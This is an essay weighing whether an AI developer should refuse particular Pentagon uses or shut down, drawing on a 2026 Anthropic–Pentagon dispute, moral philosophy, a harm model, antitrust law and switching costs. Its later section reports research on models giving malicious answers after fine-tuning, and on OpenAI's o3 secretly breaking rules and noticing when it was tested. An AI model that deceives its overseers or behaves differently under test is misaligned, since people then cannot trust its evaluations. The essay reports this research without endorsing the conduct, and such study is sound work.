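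But refusing one use leaves everyone else with the product, while closing takes it away from hospitals, schools and businesses that have no part in the dispute, and from parts of the government whose work the company supports. If Claude were still the only model on classified networks, a sudden end to updates and support could cause the problem Michael feared.

Announcing a closure in advance helps customers prepare, but it can also be a threat. Executives who say they will close unless the government changes its policy are using other people's dependence on the company to influence a public decision. They exercise more political power than Anthropic did when it refused two uses and offered to help with a transition. A company that closes without making demands avoids that objection, but its customers lose just as much.

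When the government can get what it demands from another supplier, refusing that one use is usually easier to defend than closing the company. Closing is easier to justify when the company cannot refuse one use and stay in business, for example because officials would otherwise take the model and use it for that purpose anyway. Even then, the company's leaders would need a reason serious enough to justify the harm that closing would do to everyone else.

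### Asking for regulation and then resisting

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked people who had wanted government control of AI and now opposed it, and Anthropic is an obvious target. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* notes that Amodei had called for government power to block risky models shortly before the company protested the June order.

Wiblin replies that people can support a power and still object to how officials use it. A resident can want the fire chief to be able to close streets for safety without accepting a chief who closes them at random and demands bribes. That answers the charge of simple hypocrisy. But it would be too convenient for a company to support government power only when it liked the result, so it should be able to say in advance which demands it would obey.

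Anthropic's behaviour suggests two principles, one about procedure and the other about what officials ask the company to do. Its complaint about the June order was based on procedure. A safety regulator can forbid a company to sell a dangerous product without making it take part in anything, whereas the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit uses that Anthropic considered wrong. This distinction explains why Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February but could obey the June order, despite objecting to it.

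Procedural objections alone would not justify Anthropic's February refusal. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule applied to every AI supplier, so the demand did not single out Anthropic. The later penalties did single it out, but Anthropic had already refused by then. The justification for its refusal therefore depended on its objections to the two uses.

Officials have also been inconsistent, and not only because of the unauthorised boycott. They threatened both to ban Claude as a security risk and to compel Anthropic to supply it, threats that Amodei called "inherently contradictory". He had a point, though a supplier is also a greater risk when the military depends on it.

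Anthropic has not faced the hardest test of its position. Congress could hold hearings and pass a law that requires AI companies to supply the armed forces for any lawful use and gives them a right of appeal. Such a law might meet every procedural standard Anthropic has asked for. If Anthropic still refused, its objection would rest on conscience, and it could no longer answer the charge of inconsistency by pointing to a bad process.

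## Does stopping achieve anything if a competitor will comply?

xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's clause when Amodei refused it. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* reported on 23 February 2026 that xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" of Grok on classified systems, where Claude had been the only model available. If Grok could do the same work, Anthropic may have lost a customer without protecting anyone.

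Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the harmful thing if this company did not. Executives who want to comply can argue that the harm will happen anyway, so the company may as well keep the contract and do the work more carefully than its replacement would. Anthropic's revised policy on pausing development also takes competitors' behaviour into account.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

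The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George is a chemist in poor health who has small children and cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the research will continue without him. If George declines, the job will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the work with more zeal.

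Someone who judges acts only by their results would tell George to take the job. Williams did not dispute that someone worse would replace George if he refused. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than what other people do. If George had to abandon his deepest commitments whenever someone worse was waiting to replace him, other people's plans would determine how he lived.

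In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Jonathan Glover argued that people who use the excuse in the title usually miscount the results. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover also distrusted people who refuse to take part in a wrong only to avoid doing it themselves, because they may care more about their own purity than about the victims.

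Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case closer to that of competing suppliers. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Two AI developers that both sign a harmful contract can make the same excuse, and it is no better than the shooters' excuse.

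Complicity means sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong by contributing to it. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat it as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the contributor acted, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A contribution can count even if it turned out to be unnecessary, provided it could have been necessary. One of their examples is the refugee camps in Zaire in 1994, where organisers of the Rwandan genocide controlled much of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other aid workers stayed to treat the sick. Lepora and Goodin think people can be complicit in a wrong and still be right, on balance, to stay.

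If an act directly wrongs a particular person, it probably remains wrong even if someone else would have done it. Telenor's Myanmar subsidiary handed over Zeya Thaw's call logs, and he would have had just as much reason to complain if another phone company had been ready to do the same. An act probably also remains wrong when several suppliers together make a harm possible, as in Parfit's case.

If the same people suffer the same harm or worse after a company refuses, and they would have preferred it to stay, the refusal merely spares the company from taking part. Telenor's sale of its network came close to being such a case. One sign that a company cares about the victims is that it also does something else for them, such as warning the public or going to court, both of which Anthropic did.

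### A simple model

Suppose that complying with a demand would cause an amount of harm *h*. If the company stops, a rival steps in with probability *r* and does *q* times as much harm. The expected harm after stopping is then *rqh*, so stopping averts

*h*(1 − *rq*),

less whatever good the company would have done. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose the company would do 100 units of harm by complying (*h* = 100). If a rival is 90 per cent likely to step in and would do 1.2 times as much harm, stopping adds 8 units of expected harm. If the rival is 50 per cent likely to step in and would do equal harm, stopping averts 50 units. Stopping can increase expected harm only if the rival would do more harm than the company. Otherwise, it is at worst pointless.

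Refusal and closure differ most in how much good is lost. A company that refuses one contract gives up little else of value, perhaps 2 units. A company that closes also takes its product away from every other customer and ends its safety research. If the product and research were worth 60 units, closing in the second example would do 10 units of net harm, while refusing would still do 48 units of good.

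The basic model assumes that the rival takes over immediately and that nobody learns from the refusal. Relaxing those assumptions can reverse the answer. The table starts from the first example, leaves out the lost good, and assumes that the harm builds up evenly over two years, after which Congress bans the practice.

| What changes | Calculation | Harm averted by stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 × (1 − 0.9 × 1.2) | −8 |
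| The rival needs 3 months to take over | 100 × (1 − 1.08 × 21/24) | 5.5 |
| The rival needs 8 months to take over | 100 × (1 − 1.08 × 16/24) | 28 |
| Officials make fewer such demands later, averting 15 units | −8 + 15 | 7 |
| Officials learn that punishment works, adding 15 units | −8 − 15 | −23 |
| The refusal encourages rivals, so *r* falls to 0.7 | 100 × (1 − 0.7 × 1.2) | 16 |
| The punishment frightens rivals, so *r* rises to 1 | 100 × (1 − 1 × 1.2) | −20 |

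With the two-year limit, a delay of just under two months is enough for stopping to break even. If the practice would continue for ten years, even an eight-month delay leaves stopping very slightly worse than complying. Delay is therefore most valuable when someone is likely to use the time, such as a court that is about to rule or a legislature that is debating a ban.

Executives will also be biased when they estimate *q*. Almost every developer thinks it is more careful than its competitors, and they cannot all be right. If each one complies to keep the contract away from a less careful competitor, the customer gets everything it asked for from all of them.

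### What the competitors agreed to

Before the dispute, the Pentagon had similar deals with all four leading American developers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts from July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The dispute in early 2026 was about the terms for classified networks.

xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard and has not announced any exceptions. OpenAI signed at the end of February and says it has three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract language that OpenAI published covers these unevenly.

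OpenAI obtained much of what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance. On 2 March it added a ban on intentional surveillance that expressly covers purchased personal data, the loophole Amodei had complained about. OpenAI also says the Pentagon agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for dispute about data that officials say they collected for another purpose.

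The weapons language is weaker because it goes no further than existing rules on human control. OpenAI says later changes to those rules will not loosen the contract. The contract cites one weapons directive by date, which supports this claim, but the sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. OpenAI relies more on its cloud-only service, which it says could not power a fully autonomous weapon.

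Another document raises doubts about how much control OpenAI kept. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract version released under freedom of information law asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon removed it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then told it to disregard that answer. Either way, the Pentagon wanted to change the model's behaviour as well as the contract.

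Google reportedly asked for bans on both disputed uses during its negotiations, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026). It didn't get binding bans. The agreement it signed in April says that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher, added that if the government asks, Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use.

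| Developer | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon rejected | Mass surveillance prohibited | Prohibited with no human involved | Anthropic could not monitor use |
| OpenAI | Intentional surveillance prohibited | Prohibited where existing rules require human control | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| Google | "Should not" happen | "Should not" happen without appropriate oversight | Google must adjust them on request |
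| xAI | No limit announced | No limit announced | Unknown |

OpenAI argues that its deal protects Americans better than Anthropic's original contract did because OpenAI can check what the model is doing. This is plausible for surveillance. If the Pentagon used only OpenAI, *q* might be below 1 for surveillance, and Anthropic's refusal would have done some good because the work would have gone to a supplier with stronger controls.

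But officials don't have to use only OpenAI. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). They were SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid depending on any one supplier. If OpenAI's filters block a task, an official can try Google or xAI. The harm therefore depends on the most permissive supplier whose model is good enough for the task, and OpenAI's better terms protect Americans only from what OpenAI's own model might do.

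### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Defence officials admitted in February that replacing Claude would be very difficult. They planned to finish replacing it by the end of August. In September, Emil Michael said that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other models and that the military's main targeting platform had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

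The replacement therefore took more than seven months, but the Pentagon kept using Claude during that time, as both Trump and Anthropic had said it should. An orderly transition protects soldiers and others who depend on the service, but it also removes most of the delay that makes stopping effective in the model. For the two disputed uses, there may have been almost no delay, because xAI had already agreed to permit them.

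It is harder to say whether the replacements are as good. Michael said users of the targeting platform liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he had every reason to say so. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute, though the reports of difficulty they cite date from March. One official told Vincent they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to features missing from the military's platform, such as the ability to build AI agents.

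A technical lead rarely lasts long. Anthropic briefed officials on its Mythos model in April, and by late June the officials were worried that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities. That suggests Anthropic's lead in the abilities that concerned them was under three months. In the model above, a three-month delay barely makes stopping worthwhile. A lead would matter more if a company withdrew its model immediately and the customer had no copy.

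Open-weight models make it impossible to withhold older abilities for long. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government holding a model's weights no longer depends on the developer's policies or finances. The best open-weight models are Chinese and still trail the leading closed models by some months, so Grogan went too far in claiming in March that open-weight models had already reached the frontier. The Pentagon would have good reasons not to trust a Chinese model with classified work, but Reflection, one of its eight new suppliers, is an American company that develops open-weight models.

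How much a gap of several months matters depends on the task. An agency probably doesn't need the best model to combine purchased records into profiles of individuals, but it might need the best model to find unknown flaws in well-defended software. A developer's refusal is therefore likely to achieve most when only the newest models can do what the government wants.

Refusal can also attract new suppliers. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals and investors began calling small defence AI companies after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. Some of those companies may be able to do the next disputed job, so a refusal can raise *r* for later demands even if it lowers *r* at first.

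### Project Maven after Google left

Google's departure from Project Maven in 2018 is the best-known earlier test of whether competitors will replace a company that quits military AI work. After its employees protested, Google gave up the drone-video contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

The programme grew without Google. Palantir soon took over the work, and Microsoft, Amazon and a smaller company, Clarifai, joined it. Palantir now owns the programme's main product, the Maven Smart System, which collects military and commercial data and recommends targets. Toh and Mullins write that it has assisted strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. According to *Anthropic and the Department of War* (thezvi, 2026), the system depended entirely on Claude by early 2026. Anthropic had therefore become, in effect, one of Google's replacements.

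Google's exit may have slowed the programme for a time, but there is little sign that it prevented any use of AI in targeting. Its effect on AI developers was clearer. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that developers negotiating with the Pentagon might fear a revolt like Google's. Such a fear would give them a reason to ask for limits.

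Google dropped its public pledge on weapons in February 2025. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had also closed internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise. In April 2026, almost 600 employees signed a letter against the new Pentagon deal. Google signed the deal anyway, one day later according to The Next Web. Two months earlier, it had quietly left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Google had apparently kept some of its caution from 2018, but applied it to building a particular weapon and not to selling a general-purpose model.

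*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 cases in which workers, users or campaigners challenged an AI system, including the Maven protests. Success in these cases was often partial or reversible, and it depended partly on whether the organisation had a workable alternative. The cases were chosen for variety, so the study doesn't measure how often protests succeed. But Maven fits the pattern well, since the Pentagon had other contractors and Google later changed its mind.

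### Did Anthropic's refusal change what its competitors did?

Anthropic's refusal seems to have helped OpenAI's employees and customers demand better terms. When OpenAI signed just afterwards, some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and OpenAI added its stronger surveillance language within days. Far fewer people would have known what to look for in the contract if Anthropic had not publicly explained the purchased-data problem.

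OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the supply-chain risk designation and asked it to offer every developer the same terms. This was real support, although OpenAI was taking over a competitor's work at the time.

Anthropic's punishment may have pushed other companies toward weaker terms. Before the deadline, one official acknowledged to Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for negotiations with the other three developers. Two months after the designation, when the public was paying less attention, Google signed terms weaker than OpenAI's. Nolan notes that Google could argue that refusing would now bring serious legal and business risks. So Anthropic's refusal may have improved OpenAI's contract, while its punishment may have weakened Google's. There is no way to know what either company would have signed if Anthropic had accepted the clause, but OpenAI would probably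 have found it harder to ask for limits that its main competitor had given up.

### Refusing together

If one company's refusal fails because others will comply, the obvious remedy is for all of them to refuse. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, published shortly before the February deadline, urged OpenAI and Google to do this. It argued that developers of frontier models have leverage because so few of these models exist, but only if they act together. If one developer profits from another's restraint, officials learn that pressure works. The article added that a developer cannot check whether the military's secret uses are lawful, and that companies that enable serious harm can suffer for it long afterwards.

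A joint refusal would be hard to achieve. Suppose three competitors decide independently and each has an even chance of complying. The chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent. It falls to about half if each competitor is 80 per cent likely to refuse. With eight competitors and the same likelihood of refusing, it rises to 83 per cent.

Each company also has a strong incentive to comply if all the others refuse, because it would become the only supplier on classified networks, the position Anthropic once held. xAI had already signed by 25 February, when Just Security updated its article.

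Refusal by some developers, but not all, might still have helped. Officials did not know whether Grok could fully replace Claude. If OpenAI and Google had also insisted on binding limits, the Pentagon would have had to rely on Grok, compromise, or try to compel one of the three companies under the Defense Production Act. The threat of compulsion was serious, but officials would have found it more awkward to call three of the country's leading developers security risks than to single out one.

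Some senior people at competing companies shared Anthropic's concern about surveillance. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that government use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans was the last thing he wanted. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, agreed, saying that such surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment. But neither man promised that his employer would turn down a contract. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal and called the result "shameful".

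Employees had less influence than in 2018, when Google gave in to them. Laura Nolan blamed layoffs and managers' hope that AI could replace engineers. A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the contract because the company had never clearly announced it internally.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, warned before the deadline that silence from Anthropic's competitors would almost rule out meaningful cooperation between the companies on the safe development of superintelligence. This seems to have been too pessimistic, since Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day he called for the industry to slow down together, on 12 September. But endorsing a general slowdown is much easier than giving up a contract that a competitor wants.

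A joint refusal would also strengthen the democratic objection to refusal. When Anthropic refused alone, the Pentagon could buy from someone else. If every capable developer refused the same lawful use, a few executives would decide the matter for the whole country until Congress intervened. Supporters of collective refusal need to explain why those executives should have that power, as well as why they might use it wisely in this case.

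### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law treats a company that stops alone differently from companies that agree to stop together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but a company acting alone can usually choose its customers and how quickly it develops products. Competitors can make the same choice, as long as they do so without an agreement.

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on 18 September 2026, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that public statements by the companies' executives on 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement to slow AI development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement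 by senior employees of several developers that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

The plaintiffs object to an agreement between competitors. They accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety reasons. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs also don't object if the companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation.

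Public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of such an agreement, because the executives could have shared a view without committing their companies to anything. But courts don't require a written contract, so private messages about when or how much to slow down could make the case much stronger.

If the companies did agree, arguing that slowing down was safer might not help them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that companies cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

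AI developers would be taking a serious legal risk if they agreed with one another to reject the Pentagon's terms. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay, which it soon did. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott, even if better pay would have improved the defence of poor people. AI developers could reply that they wanted to protect Americans from surveillance and weren't asking for more money, and they could cite *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Court protected a civil rights boycott of white-owned shops. But those boycotters were seeking equal rights and were not competing sellers negotiating their own contracts.

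Developers have safer ways to support each other. Each can publish the uses it will refuse before it knows what the others will do. They can also lobby Congress together, which antitrust law generally protects, or support a competitor in court. These steps might lower *r* a little, because a company that has publicly ruled out a use would be embarrassed to accept a contract for it later. They would not stop a competitor that never made such a promise.

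The government can also make some cooperation lawful. Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem in his September essay and suggested that officials mediate "or at least enable" discussions between developers. The Defense Production Act already lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. This could help developers slow down together if the administration wanted them to. It wouldn't help them refuse the administration's own demand, because the officials making the demand would have to approve the agreement.

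## What would customers and safety research lose?

A competitor that takes over after a closure also has to absorb the closed company's ordinary customers, some of whom may need months to switch. The company's research may be harder to replace, because outsiders can't look inside a model whose weights are private.

### What customers build on a model

Someone who only chats with Claude can switch to ChatGPT in minutes, perhaps losing some saved conversations and settings. Switching is usually harder for businesses. Their software sends requests to the model automatically, and the answers may go straight into a product or another program. Some run agents, which use other software to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their engineers have written instructions that suit one model and have learned where it tends to go wrong.

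After the June cut-off, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check for forgotten connections to Fable 5, such as fallback rules that could still send it requests. It also warned that a substitute model might need a new review under a company's data rules, its promises to customers or industry regulations. A company can therefore have a replacement working within a day but still be unable to use it for regulated services.

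The Pentagon had the same problem on a larger scale. A source close to Palantir, which hosts Claude on classified networks, said it was "simple to swap out the models", according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Changing the software around the model takes longer, because staff have to disconnect each integration separately and the replacement must pass a security review. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. She also worried that operators would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

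Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of the workflows in the Maven targeting platform, so it had to rebuild parts of that software. Air Force Times (2026), carrying a Reuters report, described staff who went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others stalled because they preferred Claude or expected the two sides to settle, so some of the delay came from reluctance rather than technical difficulty.

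| Source | Time needed to replace Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| Press estimate, February | At least three months |
| Official deadline | 180 days |
| Joe Saunders, a defence contractor's chief executive, March | 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system |
| Emil Michael, 10 September | About 90 per cent done after six and a half months |
| BBC report, 5 October | Finished, after a little over seven months |

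The February estimate comes from Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported the deadline. Saunders was too pessimistic, probably because the Pentagon approves software for its own networks and could speed up the process. A bank or hospital can't make an outside regulator move faster.

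Michael had predicted little disruption, and in September he told Vincent that the transition had "been great". But he admitted that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the Pentagon's dispute with its maker.

### Claude in the Iran campaign

Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, still used Claude as its main AI tool when US forces struck Iran hours after Trump's order, according to news reports that Abiri cites. Claude helped identify targets and supported intelligence assessments and battle simulations. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that on 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to another model.

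This was allowed under the six-month phase-out, but it shows what an immediate withdrawal would have interrupted. Both sides had wanted to avoid such an interruption. Two weeks before the order, a senior official said that any break would need "an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Amodei said in March that he didn't want troops to lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

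Officers who suddenly lose a targeting tool may carry on with worse information, which endangers civilians as well as troops. Even a critic of the war who might otherwise have welcomed an interruption has reason to worry about that danger.

### The June outage

The June order affected far more customers. They lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but kept Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model. For most people this was probably an annoyance.

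Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes software for lawsuits, sued the US government over the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its complaint described "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

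Fable 5 had been on public sale for only three days when Anthropic switched it off, so Legion could hardly have depended on it from long use. A company seeking an injunction also has to show irreparable harm, which encourages strong language. Still, a start-up may fail if it has promised its customers something only the newest model can do and that model disappears.

Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

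The Fable 5 outage is a poor guide to the effects of a closure. It lasted less than three weeks and left Opus 4.8 available, whereas a closure would remove both models permanently.

### Stopping with and without notice

A closure harms customers in two ways. The lasting harm is the difference between the product they lost and the best one they can still buy, and it shrinks as competitors improve. The other harm comes from the time they spend without a working service. If a customer needs *T* days to switch and gets *n* days' notice, that gap lasts

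*T* − *n* days,

or zero if *n* is at least as large as *T*. A business that needs 90 days and gets 30 will have a 60-day gap. With 90 days' notice it will have no gap, though it may still end up with a worse product.

*T* would probably be longer in a closure than it was for the Pentagon. All the developer's customers would turn to the same few competitors at once, and those competitors might not have enough computing power to serve them. Cloud companies could rent out the computers the closed developer had used, but setting them up for another company's models would take time.

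When a company is closing to prevent a harmful use, giving notice may allow that use to continue in the meantime, and it gives officials time to go to court or secure a copy of the weights. The developer can limit this by ending the disputed use immediately and keeping everyone else's service running for longer. That works only if the developer can distinguish the disputed use from other uses and controls the computers involved. Anthropic could not have distinguished the uses or controlled the computers on the Pentagon's classified networks.

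### What an orderly exit requires

Anthropic's normal policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Customers then usually move to a newer Claude model. If Anthropic closed, they would have to move to another company, which is much harder, so 60 days would be short notice. Three months would suit many businesses better, and the Pentagon's experience suggests that the most heavily integrated customers need more than six months.

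Customers also need to get their data out, including conversations, uploaded documents and records of what their agents did. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied to cloud services since September 2025, gives customers who switch providers at least 30 days to retrieve their data after the move, but this only helps if the old provider is still in business. Some things can't be exported. A customer that paid to customise Claude could keep its training examples, but the customised model would be useless without Anthropic's weights.

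Someone must run the service during the transition, which means paying for computers after revenue has started to fall and persuading enough engineers to stay at a company that is closing. A developer would need to set funds aside before announcing the closure, because it can't do either once its money is nearly gone.

Some users depend on a model emotionally. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT without warning in August 2025, users protested, some saying they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days and gave about two weeks' notice before retiring it again in February 2026.

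The robot company Embodied faced a similar problem when it closed. It made Moxie, a companion robot for children that cost about $800 and relied on language models in the cloud. In December 2024 Embodied told parents that it had run out of money and that the robots would soon stop working, and it offered advice on how to explain this to their children. It later released software that let technically skilled owners run Moxie from their own computers. A frontier developer could not do the same without publishing its weights, but it could give vulnerable users more time and tell them where to find human help.

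### What a frontier developer supplies to safety research

A frontier developer's safety researchers can study a model before anyone else has access to it, and they can examine its internal workings. In March 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. They found, for example, that it picks a rhyming word before writing the line of poetry that leads up to it. Nobody outside the company could have done this work, because it required the model's weights.

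A developer also has to make safeguards work for a product that millions of people use. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch. After the June dispute, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating safeguard bypasses. The criteria would be how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The other companies could finish the scale without Anthropic, but they would lose the developer with the most direct experience of the problem.

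Government testers would lose more, because the early access, staff and computing power that Anthropic promised them in June would end with the company.

Influence on competitors and legislators is harder to measure. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results. That September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law on AI safety, three weeks before the governor signed it. The law had many other supporters and might have passed anyway. A closed company could still publish what it knew. Legislators might trust its former employees more once they no longer had a product to sell, but the employees' knowledge would soon be out of date.

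### What outsiders have found

Safety research does not need a frontier developer of its own. Independent institutes have produced some of the most influential results of recent years, often with no more access than any paying customer has.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ranked software tasks by how long they take skilled people. In March 2025, it reported that the length of tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. Researchers anywhere can repeat that kind of study as long as some company sells frontier models.

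In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this roughly a fifth of the time on a chosen set of questions. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

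Explaining this result required access to a model's internals. OpenAI explained it in GPT-4o in June 2025 by finding patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to a malicious "persona". The same month, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found a comparable pattern in an open-weight model from Alibaba, so the explanation did not depend on OpenAI. But two of the four researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and outside research relies on the big developers for people as well as models.

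Outsiders can also train models themselves. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, some of them at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained a model on data from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons. The model resisted long attempts to teach it that material. It had 6.9 billion weights, which is tiny by frontier standards, so the method still needs testing on larger models.

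Other work would have been impossible without a developer's help. In September 2025 OpenAI and the safety institute Apollo Research reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training cut this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 from 13 per cent of tests to 0.4 per cent, but o3 also became better at noticing when it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Apollo could design the tests itself but needed OpenAI to retrain the model. In June 2026 the US government's testing body, CAISI, also needed Anthropic's cooperation to examine Fable 5's old and new safeguards.

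These cases suggest that outside researchers need some frontier developer to cooperate, but not any particular one. If Anthropic closed, researchers could still study OpenAI's and Google's models on whatever terms those companies allowed. The loss would be greater if Anthropic had given researchers more access than the others did, or if the remaining developers became less open because they had one fewer competitor to compare themselves with.

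Public access may also become less useful. If developers keep more of their strongest models off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, outsiders will need an invitation to study those models.

### Researchers shut out by nationality

The June order also interrupted research inside Anthropic. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) noted that it covered the company's employees, "many of whom are foreign nationals". Those without permanent residence had to wait until the government eased the controls, partly on 26 June and fully on 30 June.

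Officials wanted Anthropic to repair Fable 5's safeguards, but their order barred many of the researchers who might have helped from using the model. Those researchers could still work with Opus 4.8, and Anthropic finished its new classifier before the controls ended, so the damage was probably modest.

There is little reliable information about individuals. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out of His Own Company's Most Powerful* named Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had just joined the company, but called him the "fictional face" of the ban. Karpathy was born abroad, but that doesn't establish his citizenship.

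If a developer closed, its foreign researchers on the common H-1B work visa would generally have up to 60 days after losing their jobs to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the United States. Some would have to abandon their projects or take the first job available.

### Would the research continue elsewhere?

People who favour stopping can reply that researchers keep their skills when they leave a developer. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, joined Anthropic within two weeks to continue the work. If a developer shut down, its safety staff could likewise join competitors, government institutes or universities.

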